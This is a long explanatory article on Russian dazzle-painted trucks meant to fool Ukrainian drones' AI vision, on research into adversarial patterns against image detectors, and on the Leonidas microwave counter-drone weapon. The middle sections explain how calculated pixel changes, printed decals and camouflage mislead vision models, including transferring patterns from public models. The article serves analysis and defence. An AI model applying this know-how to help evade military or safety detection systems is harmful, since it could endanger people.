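Some kinds of poisoning avoid most of this problem. Monash University and the Australian Federal Police are developing Silverer, a tool that lets people alter their pictures before posting them. It is meant to hinder criminals who make deepfakes and child abuse material, according to the Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime*. If the tool works, the people most likely to get bad results are the ones misusing the pictures. The owner of the bicycle site, by contrast, cannot control who receives the wrong figure for a brake bolt.

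## Striped trucks in Ukraine: patterns that mislead machine vision

Photographs of Russian military trucks with black and white stripes over their usual dark green began to circulate at the end of May 2026. Ukrainian drones were using vehicle-recognition software to hunt Russian trucks far behind the front, and the Russians probably hoped that the stripes would confuse it. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether the stripes worked. Tests of similar patterns suggest that paint can hide a vehicle from a particular model for a time, but it also makes the vehicle easier for people to see.

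### The trucks and the drones that hunt them

The Ukrainian outlet United24 Media relayed a 30 May report of a striped KamAZ truck. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described KamAZ and Ural trucks painted in two patterns, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and the other of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both patterns covered most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres.

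Ukraine was then attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* ("A tactic from 100 years ago"), citing The Telegraph, reports that mid-range strikes quadrupled between February and May. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May.

One of the main weapons was the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene drone that costs a few thousand dollars. Its software was trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military vehicles. An operator selects an object, which the software may already have flagged, and the drone dives on it without further steering, so one person can oversee several drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* adds that the operator can confirm or adjust the target before the drone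 attacks. Some experts think the Hornet could find and strike targets by itself, but a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike.

The pattern is known as dazzle camouflage, which the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised in 1917 to protect ships from German submarines. A submarine's crew had to judge a ship's course and speed through a periscope, from clues such as the height of its masts, and the clashing shapes made this harder without hiding the ship. On a truck, the pattern is meant to stop a program from recognising the vehicle.

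Opinions differ on whether the stripes work. UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* ("'Zebra' camouflage may fool Ukrainian drones") reports that Ukrainian analysts thought the paint made almost no sense against machine vision, because dazzle was designed to mislead optical rangefinders aimed at large, distant ships. That shows only that dazzle's original purpose doesn't apply to trucks. A Russian military blogger also doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms, and thought only combat experience would settle the matter. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the tactic may be more effective than many people realise.

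None of them had measurements. Comparing how often drones hit striped and plain trucks on the same roads would help, as would testing the Hornet's own software on pictures of both. Neither side has much reason to publish such results. Brave1's spokesman said that Ukraine was adapting continuously and declined to give specifics.

### Tyres on aircraft wings

Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. From about August 2023, satellite pictures showed bombers and strike aircraft at Russian air bases with old tyres on their wings and fuselages. The news outlet The War Zone suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that find their targets by comparing the camera's view with a stored picture.

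In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a discussion of AI and data that many computer vision models have trouble recognising a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings. This supports the idea behind the tactic, but Moore gave no figures and did not describe a missile that had missed because of tyres.

Image matching also differs from the recognition a Hornet uses. A missile with a stored picture of a bomber can fail if the bomber no longer resembles that picture. Its owner may be able to fix this by loading a new picture, and a commercial satellite had photographed a Tu-95 bomber with tyres on it on 28 August 2023. A model trained on thousands of pictures is harder to update, but those pictures vary more, so it may tolerate more change.

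RFE/RL reports that Russian forces have also used paint to create decoys, putting outlines of submarines and aircraft on their bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete.

### Why software may not recognise a striped truck

The simplest explanation of how dazzle paint could work is distribution shift. Humphreys says the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", so they no longer look like the model's training images.

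Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, attributes paint's effect on machine vision to the way models are trained. A model learns which colours, textures and patterns go with each label, but nobody tells it that a truck has a cab, a cargo bed and wheels. If most of the Russian trucks in the training pictures are forest green and many carry a "Z", the model may come to rely on the colour and the letter, which a person would ignore.

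Developers' caution could make the paint more effective. De Cubber says a weapon's target list must stay tightly constrained, because a model that learned to recognise military buses must not extend the category to school buses. But narrow categories also make a model more likely to reject a military truck that looks odd.

Stripes can hide a truck from a detector, a model that finds and labels objects in a picture, even if the model doesn't mistake the truck for something else. The detector gives each possible object a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and stripes lower a truck's score from 0.6 to 0.45, the detector no longer reports the truck to the operator.

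A crew can try to mislead a drone this way without knowing anything about its software. It only needs a pattern that the drone's developers are unlikely to have collected images of. The crew can test stripes on publicly available detectors, but it can't tell whether the paint works against the drone's own model, which may respond differently.

### How tiny changes add up

Someone who knows the model can calculate a pattern instead of guessing one. This computed adversarial input can work even when it hardly changes how the picture looks.

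The easiest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), w₁ to wₙ are their weights, and b is a constant. If the score is above zero, the classifier labels the image "truck". A brighter pixel raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if its weight is negative.

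Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels and the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, is 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.02, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. Each change lowers the score a little, and none of them cancel out:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

An ordinary digital image has 256 levels of brightness, so a change of 0.02 is about five levels, which most people would not notice. But it lowers a truck's score from +1 to −1. With the usual formula for turning such scores into probabilities, the estimated probability that the image shows a truck falls from 73 to 27 per cent.

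Random changes of the same size do far less because most of them cancel out. If all the weights are 0.01 in size, the typical shift is:

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02

This is a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieved, which helps explain why a grainy image seldom misleads a model, while a calculated pattern does so easily.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an attack's effect on a classifier's output grows with the number of pixels, even if the change to each one stays the same, so large pictures give more room for attack. They tried such an attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent when they changed each pixel by 0.25. The change was visible but left the digits readable.

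For small changes to an image, an attacker can treat a neural network as if it were linear. The attacker calculates, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. With a change of only 0.007 per pixel, Goodfellow and colleagues altered how GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, classified a photograph.

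*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the conclusion that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. It found that an ordinary picture and its altered version usually fall in different linear regions of the network, and that the network's response is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum above is therefore exact for linear classifiers but only partly explains why the attack also works on the networks in drones.

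The altered pictures often also mislead other models, including some with a different design or different training data. Someone who could not obtain a drone's software might therefore calculate a pattern on a public model and hope that it also misleads the drone. Captured drones are a better source than public models. Ukrainian investigators found readable object-recognition code in the wreckage of a Russian drone, and Russia might learn as much from a Hornet that failed to explode.

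### The turtle and the rifle

Changing each pixel by two per cent works only if the attacker can edit the image, but a truck's crew can change only the truck. The crew doesn't know from what angle and distance, or in what light, a drone will film it, and the drone's camera adds noise. Early adversarial images often stopped working when printed and photographed from another angle.

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology solved much of this problem in 2017 with a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle, an example that lawyers have since borrowed for scenarios about mistaken attacks. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, looked for one surface pattern that would work on average over a whole range of viewing conditions. They called the method Expectation Over Transformation. Their goal was to find the pattern x′ that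 gives the highest value of:

average over t of [ log P(rifle | t(x′)) − λ × D(t(x′), t(x)) ]

x is the turtle's normal colouring and t is one set of viewing conditions, so t(x′) is the picture a camera would take of the altered turtle under those conditions. P is the probability the classifier gives to "rifle". D measures how different the altered and normal turtles look, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily to penalise that difference.

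The program began with the normal colouring and rendered the turtle in a batch of random conditions. It calculated which changes to the surface would raise the average, made them, and repeated the process with new conditions. The turtle could face any direction, and the program also varied its position and distance, the background, the lighting and the camera noise. It varied the colours too, because colour printers are inaccurate.

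The researchers then printed the turtle and photographed it 100 times from many sides. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 per cent of the photographs, another wrong object in 16 per cent and a turtle in 2 per cent. It had recognised an unaltered printed turtle every time. A pattern meant to make a baseball pass for an espresso worked less well, producing the label "espresso" in 59 per cent of photographs and the correct label in 10 per cent. The researchers had picked both false labels at random. When the classifier didn't label the turtle a "rifle", it often chose "revolver" or "holster", so the pattern had still moved the result close to the intended label.

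This showed that a calculated pattern can survive changes of angle and light, but fooling a drone is harder. The simulated camera's distance varied by only a fifth, while a truck grows from a few pixels to fill the frame as a drone dives at it. The researchers also had full knowledge of the classifier. It only had to name the object in the picture, whereas a drone's detector must first find it. They noted that a wider range of conditions requires a larger change to the surface.

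### Patches and camouflage on newer detectors

Researchers have since turned to detectors and vehicles, though they often test on scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) ran its real-world tests on 1:24 scale models of an Audi. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used a 1:18 model car and reported success rates between 66 and 73 per cent against three groups of AI models. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected its pictures onto 3D-printed scenes and reported a 100 per cent success rate, but on a small number of images.

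There is a reasonable case for using toys, since a model one-eighteenth the size, photographed from one-eighteenth the distance, fills the same part of the picture as the real vehicle. But the paint, the haze between the truck and the drone, and the drone's movement don't scale down in the same way.

Outdoor tests with full-size cars are rarer. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) report tests on cars with large printed sheets on the roof or on the ground around them, filmed from about 40 metres up on a building and from a drone at about 60 metres. The detector's confidence that a car was present fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level.

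In simulation, patches around the car lowered the detector's confidence most. Outdoors, patches on the roof generally did better, probably because they stay in place and move with the car. The test used YOLOv3, a 2018 detector, and the attackers had full knowledge of it. The paper credits its outdoor results to a 2022 study by other researchers, so they may be some years old. Those results include no comparison with an ordinary printed sheet of the same size, so part of the drop could come from covering the roof.

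*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) shows how much that omission can matter. The researchers designed a two-metre roof decal to mislead detectors, using only printable colours, and compared it with an ordinary decal of the same size in thousands of simulated aerial pictures. Four detectors missed 3 to 5 per cent of vehicles with the adversarial decal and 1 to 5 per cent of those with the ordinary one. The adversarial decal never raised the miss rate by more than 1.8 percentage points over the ordinary one.

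The decal did better against some segmentation models, which mark the pixels that belong to a vehicle instead of drawing a box around it. Against one of these, it succeeded 69 per cent of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres but less than 4 per cent of the time at 50 to 63 metres, because the camera could no longer make out the detail. Paint over a whole truck can use much larger shapes, so it should keep working from farther away.

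The same study helps explain why published demonstrations can look impressive. When the researchers calculated a separate printable decal for each of 24 pictures, all 24 attacks succeeded. A single decal meant for all vehicles, heights and positions succeeded in 42 per cent of the same pictures. A truck's crew needs the single decal because it can't choose the drone's angle.

They also printed decals, put them on two die-cast models and photographed them. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded. Zero out of 21 still leaves room for a modest success rate. The highest rate consistent with that result, at the usual 95 per cent level, is:

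1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

The simulation had predicted about 12 per cent, so the test can't show whether the decals work worse in reality than in simulation. The researchers say nobody should cite the test as a result for full-size vehicles outdoors.

Clothing designed to hide people has shown more promise. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated a pattern for a shirt and trousers using one detector and tested it on eight. In digital tests, the detectors missed the wearer between 40 and 96 per cent of the time. The choice of starting detector matters a lot, as the range was 14 to 79 per cent when the researchers used a different one. They also printed the clothes, used a drone to film a person wearing them outdoors, and report that the pattern still worked as the wearer moved and the distance changed, though one wearer is a small sample. Distance matters a lot too, and training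 the pattern at several apparent sizes raised its digital success rate from 59 to 93 per cent against the detector it was calculated on.

The tests support modest expectations for the striped trucks. Large patterns can lower a detector's confidence outdoors, but the effect varies widely with the model, the height and the baseline used for comparison. None of the tests used the Russian stripes, and no evidence has emerged that anyone designed them to fool a particular model.

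### Heat, radar and movement

The paint has to mislead every sensor that the drone relies on, whereas a microwave weapon disrupts the drone's electronics whatever its model has learned. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones, which detect the heat of engines and bodies. Dazzle paint would offer very little protection if the drone relies mainly on its thermal camera. In the same article, republished by Modern Ghana as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, says the paint's effectiveness depends on how the drone combines its cameras and on whether the paint itself reduces the heat that the truck gives off.

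*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) measures how much a second sensor can help a port whose cameras use AI to pick out hostile uncrewed boats. Calculated patterns on the hull hid a boat from the camera's model in up to 29 per cent of attempts. No pattern made the model label a hostile boat as harmless in any of the 420 combinations tested. A boat hidden this way still appears on radar, and the mismatch can raise an alarm.

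Physical disguise is harder to deal with, because a hostile boat fitted out as a fishing boat appears on both sensors and the camera gives it a harmless label. Reifschneider therefore tested ways to check whether a boat's movement fits its label, using recorded tracks of real boats that switched to a simulated attack partway. A check on how quickly the boat was closing on the port flagged 94 to 95 per cent of direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots by boats that the camera had labelled recreational, while a check on speed alone flagged 12 per cent. Together, the two checks raised false alarms for 4.9 per cent of harmless traffic and 12.3 per cent of recreational boats. An attacker who approaches slowly enough can still avoid both checks, but from six nautical miles away that takes at least half an hour.

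A drone could similarly use movement to detect vehicles, since something the size of a truck that moves along a road at 60 kilometres an hour is almost certainly a vehicle, whatever its colours. Movement can't show whether the vehicle is military, but the stripes may, which would help the drone's operator more than the truck's crew.

### What the operator sees

People can still recognize a striped truck as a truck, and the stripes make it very conspicuous. Newdick thinks such paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a drone's camera. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, expected the paint to have little effect once an operator had the truck in their sights, and noted that an operator with a thermal camera might not even see the stripes.

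The paint's value therefore depends on when in the flight the software is used. Newdick presumes the Russians wanted to avoid detection while the drone is searching. One Russian blogger thought the aim was to confuse the Hornet in the last part of its flight, after the operator has chosen the target. Confusing it then seems less likely to work, because software can follow a chosen object without recognising it as a truck, and bold stripes may even make it easier to follow.

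An example with invented numbers shows how the search could go either way. Suppose that the software flags 90 per cent of plain trucks but only 60 per cent of striped ones. A busy operator with several screens spots 30 per cent of plain trucks without help and 50 per cent of striped ones. If the software and the operator miss trucks independently, the chance that at least one of them notices the truck is:

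plain: 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93

striped: 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

The paint helps the Russians here. Now suppose that the operator has a single screen and spots 50 per cent of plain trucks and 90 per cent of striped ones:

plain: 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

striped: 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96

The advantage has gone. Stripes are more useful when each operator has more drones to watch, and they would be most useful against a drone that searches without anyone watching. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's own Radionavigation Lab at UT Austin, predicts that such tactics will become common as AI takes over more of the work from remote operators.

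A less visible pattern would avoid the trade-off. Yan and colleagues tried to make one by keeping their clothing close to ordinary military colours, which raised its similarity score with its surroundings from 64 to 75 per cent. Shrestha and colleagues found that such limits can make a pattern less effective. In one matched comparison, the success rate of a small decal fell from 4.2 to 0.1 per cent once it had to be printable and resemble an ordinary design.

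### How long a paint scheme stays useful

Humphreys expects any particular paint job to be useful only briefly. Ukraine's developers can retrain the model on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, but the Russians could then change the pattern, and the model would need retraining again.

Retraining works well against a trick the developers have already seen. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial pictures of handwritten digits, and its error rate on new pictures made by the same method fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. When it was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent. Strom's survey found that such training fails against more complex attacks, but painted stripes are simple and ought to be easier to learn than a pattern calculated to defeat the retrained model.

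None of the experts who spoke to reporters said how many days or weeks this would take, but a rough estimate is possible. Thousands of images need not take long to film. Woo and Lee's largest outdoor set had 5,225 frames at 25 frames a second:

5,225 ÷ 25 = 209 seconds

Three and a half minutes of film would be enough in quantity, but those frames showed only a few cars, and a model needs to see many striped trucks in different places and weather. If a tenth of the 130 logistics vehicles struck in May had been striped, Ukraine would have had close-up film of about 13 striped vehicles that month, or 65 if half had been striped. Drones also film many trucks that they don't hit, and developers can add stripes to old pictures digitally.

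People then have to label the pictures, retrain and test the model, and load it onto the drones. With computer-generated stripes, all this could plausibly take from a few days to two or three weeks. If the developers insisted on varied film of real trucks, it could take one or two months. A paint scheme that stays rare would remain effective longer, because it produces little film and gives the developers less reason to retrain the model.

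The crews can probably move faster than that, since repainting a truck is a small job. RFE/RL suggested the swirling pattern might show that the designs were already evolving, but the two patterns appeared within days of each other, which looks more like experimentation than a response to retraining. Newdick, citing Moore, suggests that programmers could spend a great deal of time on one pattern and gain very little once the next appeared. Marijan sees the paint as part of a war of attrition, in which each side gains small advantages and makes the other waste resources.

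Retraining can also put civilians at risk. Newdick suggests that Ukraine could teach drones to hunt for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that a model trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag things that resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a design on a building. Civilian and military vehicles share the roads that the Hornets patrol, so such an error could kill someone if the operator missed it.

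Developers could avoid much of this by making the model depend less on surface appearance. Woo and Lee suggest encouraging detectors to rely on a vehicle's stable shape and structure. Repainting would reduce such a model's accuracy less, and crews would have to disguise the truck's outline as well as its colours.

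## The Leonidas microwave weapon against drone swarms

High-power microwave (HPM) weapons act on a drone's electronics, so retraining its model doesn't protect it. Leonidas, made by the US company Epirus, is probably the best-known HPM weapon for use against drones. In a demonstration in August 2025, it disabled all 61 drones flown against it, 49 of them with one pulse. Epirus hasn't disclosed how far away the drones were or whether any had shielding, and the US military is still working out what the weapon costs to own.

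### Drones with no signal to jam

Jamming can't stop a drone that flies without a radio link. Software steers some of these drones, like those recovered near Zaporizhzhia. Others trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands. Epirus (2026) cites a Ukrainian minister's statement that Russia has fibre-optic drones with a range of 31 miles (about 50 kilometres).

Both kinds still need electronics to fly. A quadcopter stays level because a flight computer keeps reading its motion sensors and adjusting the speed of its four motors. If that computer stops, the drone falls. A drone that finds its own targets usually needs more computing power, and a fault in the extra hardware could leave it flying but unable to recognise a target such as a truck. Autonomy therefore makes jamming less useful but leaves drones vulnerable to microwave weapons.

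### What a microwave pulse does to a circuit

Microwaves are a kind of radio wave. A radio wave's electric field pushes electrons along any metal it meets, which is how an aerial picks up a broadcast. The wires to a drone's motors and the copper tracks on its circuit boards act as accidental aerials. For a short wire, a rough upper limit is:

voltage ≈ field strength × length of the wire

A five-centimetre wire in a field of 300 volts per metre could pick up as much as 15 volts. The voltage is usually much lower, because the wire rarely lines up with the field and the casing blocks some of it. But even a few volts matter, because digital sensors signal with a few volts and analogue ones with only a few thousandths of a volt, according to *Review of Intentional Electromagnetic Interference on UAV Sensor Modules and Experimental Study* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022).

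The extra voltage can make a chip misread a signal, and the computer may then reset itself. A drone close to the ground may crash before its computer has restarted. The computer can also stop responding until someone turns it off and on. A much stronger pulse drives enough current through a chip to overheat it and damage it permanently. *Failure Mechanism of pHEMT in Navigation LNA under UWB EMP* explains that pulses get in through antennas, sensors and gaps in the casing. The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion also induces voltages in wires, but over a vastly larger area.

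In one set of tests that Kim and colleagues reviewed, electronics began to malfunction at a few hundred volts per metre, and permanent damage began at around 15,000 to 25,000 volts per metre. Another experiment exposed a commercial quadcopter to steadily stronger pulses. The pulses directly disturbed its compass and the signals to its motors. As the motors changed speed, its other motion sensors picked up the vibration.

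Kim and colleagues point out that an attacker using this much power can't make the drone do anything in particular. A microwave weapon can stop a drone's software from running, but it can't make the software mistake a truck for a bus.

### Why extra range needs so much power

A microwave beam spreads out as it travels, so the energy that reaches each square metre falls with the square of the distance. Field strength depends on the square root of that energy, which means it falls in simple proportion to distance:

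E = k × √P ÷ R

E is the field strength at the drone, P is the transmitter's power, R is the distance, and k stands for how tightly the antenna focuses the beam. The field is half as strong at twice the distance. A weapon with the same antenna needs a hundred times the power to produce the same field ten times as far away.

The same formula shows why a microwave weapon probably makes most drones malfunction instead of burning them out. Suppose a drone malfunctions at 300 volts per metre and suffers permanent damage at 15,000, which is 50 times that field. A weapon just strong enough to make this drone malfunction at 500 metres could destroy its circuits only within 10 metres. These distances are only an illustration, because the thresholds vary a great deal with the drone and the type of pulse. Epirus describes a "full kill" of critical electronics, but it hasn't reported in its announcements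 whether any of the fallen drones would have worked again.

The formula also helps in judging manufacturers' claims about range. Daigle (2025) reported in *Microwave platform from Epirus ordered by U.S. Army office* that Epirus expects its second-generation system to have more than double the range of the first, with up to 30 per cent more power. But 30 per cent more power would add only about 14 per cent to the range, since √1.3 ≈ 1.14. The rest would have to come from other changes, such as longer pulses, and Epirus hasn't published measurements that would let outsiders check.

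### Camp Atterbury, August 2025

The Pentagon had already tested Leonidas itself in April 2022, when its counter-drone office invited three companies to Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona and sent drones towards their microwave systems one or two at a time. Defense News' *Pentagon tests high-power microwave systems against drones* (2022) reports that the Epirus system worked at ranges the lead tester compared to those of equipment already in the field. Raytheon's worked only at shorter ranges, and Leonardo DRS's had no antenna, so the testers could only measure the power it generated.

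Epirus ran the demonstration itself at Camp Atterbury, an Indiana National Guard base. Epirus (2025) says the guests represented the US Defense Department, other US agencies and nine allied countries. Axios's *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025) reports that no other news outlet was there. Epirus dates the test to 26 August, which fits Axios's account of a test on Tuesday. Army Recognition's *US Army Demonstrates Epirus Leonidas Electromagnetic Weapon to Neutralize 49 Drones Simultaneously* (2025) gives 28 August, the day Axios published its article.

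The demonstration had five scenarios. Leonidas first disabled three drones approaching from one side and then three from the other. Next, an audience member chose one of two drones flying close together, and the operators brought it down without affecting the other, which they disabled afterwards. They then dropped a single drone into a zone chosen in advance. In the fourth scenario, they disabled three drones at different distances simultaneously. Finally, they brought down a swarm of 49 with one pulse.

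6 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 49 = 61

A score of 61 out of 61 is less informative than it looks, because the drones were not 61 separate trials. The swarm contained only two types of drone, and a pulse strong enough to stop one drone will probably stop others of the same type at a similar distance. Counted by engagement, the weapon succeeded seven times out of seven. The highest failure rate consistent with that record, at the usual 95 per cent level, is:

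1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

Seven successes therefore don't rule out a failure rate of one in three engagements, even under the same conditions. The conditions probably suited the weapon, since Epirus describes the event as "optimized for in-person viewing" and limited by the site's range restrictions. Axios calls the 49 drones quadcopters, but Epirus didn't name the models or say how far away they were, whether they had shielding, or whether pilots or software steered them. But the company used its first-generation system from 2022, so newer versions may do better.

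In June 2026, operators at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico fired a US Army prototype derived from Leonidas at 12 drones, and all 12 fell. Scoles reports in *The Pentagon tests lasers and microwaves against drone swarms* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was visiting the range to see the weapons, so this too was a demonstration for a senior official.

### The drone on a cable

In December 2025 Epirus used a vehicle-mounted Leonidas to disable a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable, and released video of the test in January 2026. The company believes this was the first time electromagnetic interference had disabled such a drone. Army Recognition's *U.S. Demonstrates Microwave Weapon Defeating Fiber-Optic FPV Drones* (2026) explains that this was possible because the drone still depends on its flight controller, power supply and processors, even if the pilot has perfect control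 through the cable.

Epirus says the test took place at a US government site but does not name the site, the drone model or the distance. *Epirus Demonstrates Successful HPM Effects Against Fiber-Optic FPV Drones* (James, 2026) describes the event as "government-monitored", and *U.S. Firm Demos Electronic Suppression of Fiber Optic-equipped FPV Drones* (Defensemirror.com, 2026) puts the distance at several hundred metres. Neither detail is in the company's announcement. If that distance is right, it is one of the few public clues to the weapon's range, but one drone on one occasion is little evidence of reliability.

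The test supports the basic argument for using microwaves against autonomous drones, because the microwaves could not have stopped the test drone by cutting its pilot's radio link. The evidence is still indirect, since a self-steering drone may have a different computer, wiring and casing.

### Prototypes, contracts and rivals

The US Army received its first Leonidas prototype in late 2023 and had four by May 2024. It has since sent some of them to the Middle East and the Pacific as an experiment, according to Military Times' *Marine Corps to get ‘production-ready’ microwave drone swarm killer* (2026). Monsoon rain leaked into one, and Epirus improved the waterproofing. In October 2026, Defense Daily's *BAE Systems Unveils Prototype High Power Microwave System For Killing Drone Swarms* reported that three of the first-generation systems were operating in the area of US Central Command, which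 covers the Middle East. Neither report mentions Leonidas bringing down a hostile drone.

The prototypes were meant to protect fixed and semi-fixed sites from swarms of drones weighing up to about 55 pounds (25 kilograms). *The U.S. Army's Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC) System*, an April 2026 Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, reported that the Army had ordered two more but planned no purchases after that, and that it now seemed likely to dispose of the microwave systems without issuing them to units.

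In October 2026 the Army instead reworked its order for the two newer systems into an $18 million contract for mobile ones. Epirus's chief executive, Andy Lowery, credits the change to Lieutenant General Frank Lozano, who had concluded that fixed directed-energy weapons (lasers or microwaves) made little sense for the future Army. The Vanguard USA, relaying an interview in Tectonic Defense, reports that Epirus will deliver a mix of large vehicle-mounted units and smaller ones with about a third of the power and range. Nobody has published how many units Epirus will deliver, when, or which vehicles will carry them. The US Marine Corps has separately ordered a ruggedised version for $11 million, due in early 2027.

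Mounting the weapon on a vehicle partly makes up for its short range. It can protect only what is near it, but the vehicle can take it where it is needed, including alongside supply trucks like those that Hornet drones attack in Ukraine.

Leonidas is also part of a trial that Congress ordered the Pentagon to run at bases in the United States. In May 2026 the War Department's *Site Selections Announced for Directed-Energy Counter-Drone Program* (2026) named five sites, in Arizona, Texas, Washington State, North Dakota and Missouri. The Pentagon chose the weapons in October. Three are lasers, and Leonidas is the only one that uses microwaves. Military Times reported that the announcement didn't say which weapon would go to which base.

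Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the task force in charge, told reporters in August that tests had already proved the science. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military to host directed energy ‘shoot-off’ amid governmentwide counter-drone push*, reports that ordinary service members will operate and maintain the weapons for 365 days, work that usually requires company representatives. The trial should show how much power the weapons need, how often they break, and whether a base can use them without disrupting its own work.

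Other companies have begun to compete. BAE Systems unveiled a microwave weapon in October 2026 after four years of work for a Pentagon customer it didn't name. BAE has built one prototype, which it says can defeat fibre-optic drones and is ready for trials with troops abroad. In November the Turkish company Aselsan released a video of its Ejderha ("Dragon") system bringing down 51 drones at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Defense firm’s EMP ‘Dragon’ weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously*. That is two more than Epirus's figure, but the number of drones is a poor measure of a weapon unless the distance and the type of drone are known.

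Lasers are ahead in the competition for orders. The task force is holding a contest at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah by mid-December 2026, and successful systems may receive orders immediately. All seven invited teams are bringing lasers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Picks Seven Laser Teams for Dugway Drone Shoot-Off* (2026).

### What a shot costs

Supporters of these weapons often compare the price of a shot with that of a missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a shot from an electrically powered laser costs as much as the electricity it uses, and the same reasoning applies to a microwave pulse. Ross objects that this leaves out the price of the weapon. If a system costs 6 million dollars and fires once a year, Ross told reporters, "you can't tell me that that shot only costs 8 cents".

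The full cost looks more like this:

cost per shot = (purchase price + upkeep) ÷ number of shots + electricity

If the 6-million-dollar system lasts ten years, each shot costs about 600,000 dollars at one shot a year, or about 600 dollars at a thousand shots a year, ignoring upkeep. Electricity accounts for only 8 cents of the cost per shot.

The fairest comparison is with whatever else would have stopped the drones. If a small interceptor missile costs 30,000 dollars, an invented but plausible price, the microwave system pays for itself after:

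6,000,000 ÷ 30,000 = 200 drones

Four swarms the size of the one at Camp Atterbury would almost be enough. If defenders can use interceptor drones that cost 1,000 dollars each, the threshold rises to 6,000 attacking drones, and few American bases are likely to face that many.

Actual prices have so far been higher than Ross's example. The Army paid 66.1 million dollars for four prototypes under its first contract, or about 16.5 million each, and 43.5 million for two under its second, or nearly 22 million each. The second contract also covered testing, support equipment and spare parts, and prototypes usually cost more than weapons in regular production. But at 22 million dollars, the system would have to stop more than 700 drones to cost less per drone than the 30,000-dollar missile.

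Even so, a base might reasonably buy a weapon it hardly ever fires. Lowery compares Leonidas to a goalkeeper that stops drones that other defences miss or that arrive in overwhelming numbers. In that role, its value depends on the damage a swarm would do after the missiles had run out, which the cost per shot doesn't measure. Ross's objection to the 8-cent figure still holds, especially for bases in the United States, where attacks are rare.

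### Drones with better protection

A metal casing keeps out some of the microwave energy. If it cuts the field inside the drone to a tenth, the weapon needs a hundred times the power to have the same effect, or the drone has to be ten times closer.

*Uncertainty-Aware Performance Modeling of High-Power Microwave Counter-UAV Engagements* (Khalil, Wang and Choi, 2025) models how a drone's toughness affects the chance that microwave pulses will work against it, allowing for the drone's movement, imperfect aim and bad weather. Against an easily upset drone, each pulse had about a 40 per cent chance of working, and a rapid series had a more than 99 per cent chance within a tenth of a second. Against a drone that could withstand ten times as much energy, the chance was about 0.02 per cent per pulse and only about 20 per cent after a full second of firing.

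Even the 20 per cent may be too high, because it assumes that every pulse is an independent attempt, whereas a shielded drone that has survived a hundred identical pulses will probably survive the next one. The researchers also checked their calculations against simulations with the same assumptions, not against real drones.

The weapon could still work against such a drone at shorter range, because distance mattered more than any other factor in the model. The energy that reaches the drone falls with the square of the distance, so delivering ten times the energy requires the drone to be about 3.2 times closer (√10 ≈ 3.2). A system that works at 600 metres against an ordinary drone would work against the tougher one only within about 190 metres, a distance that a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers in less than ten seconds.

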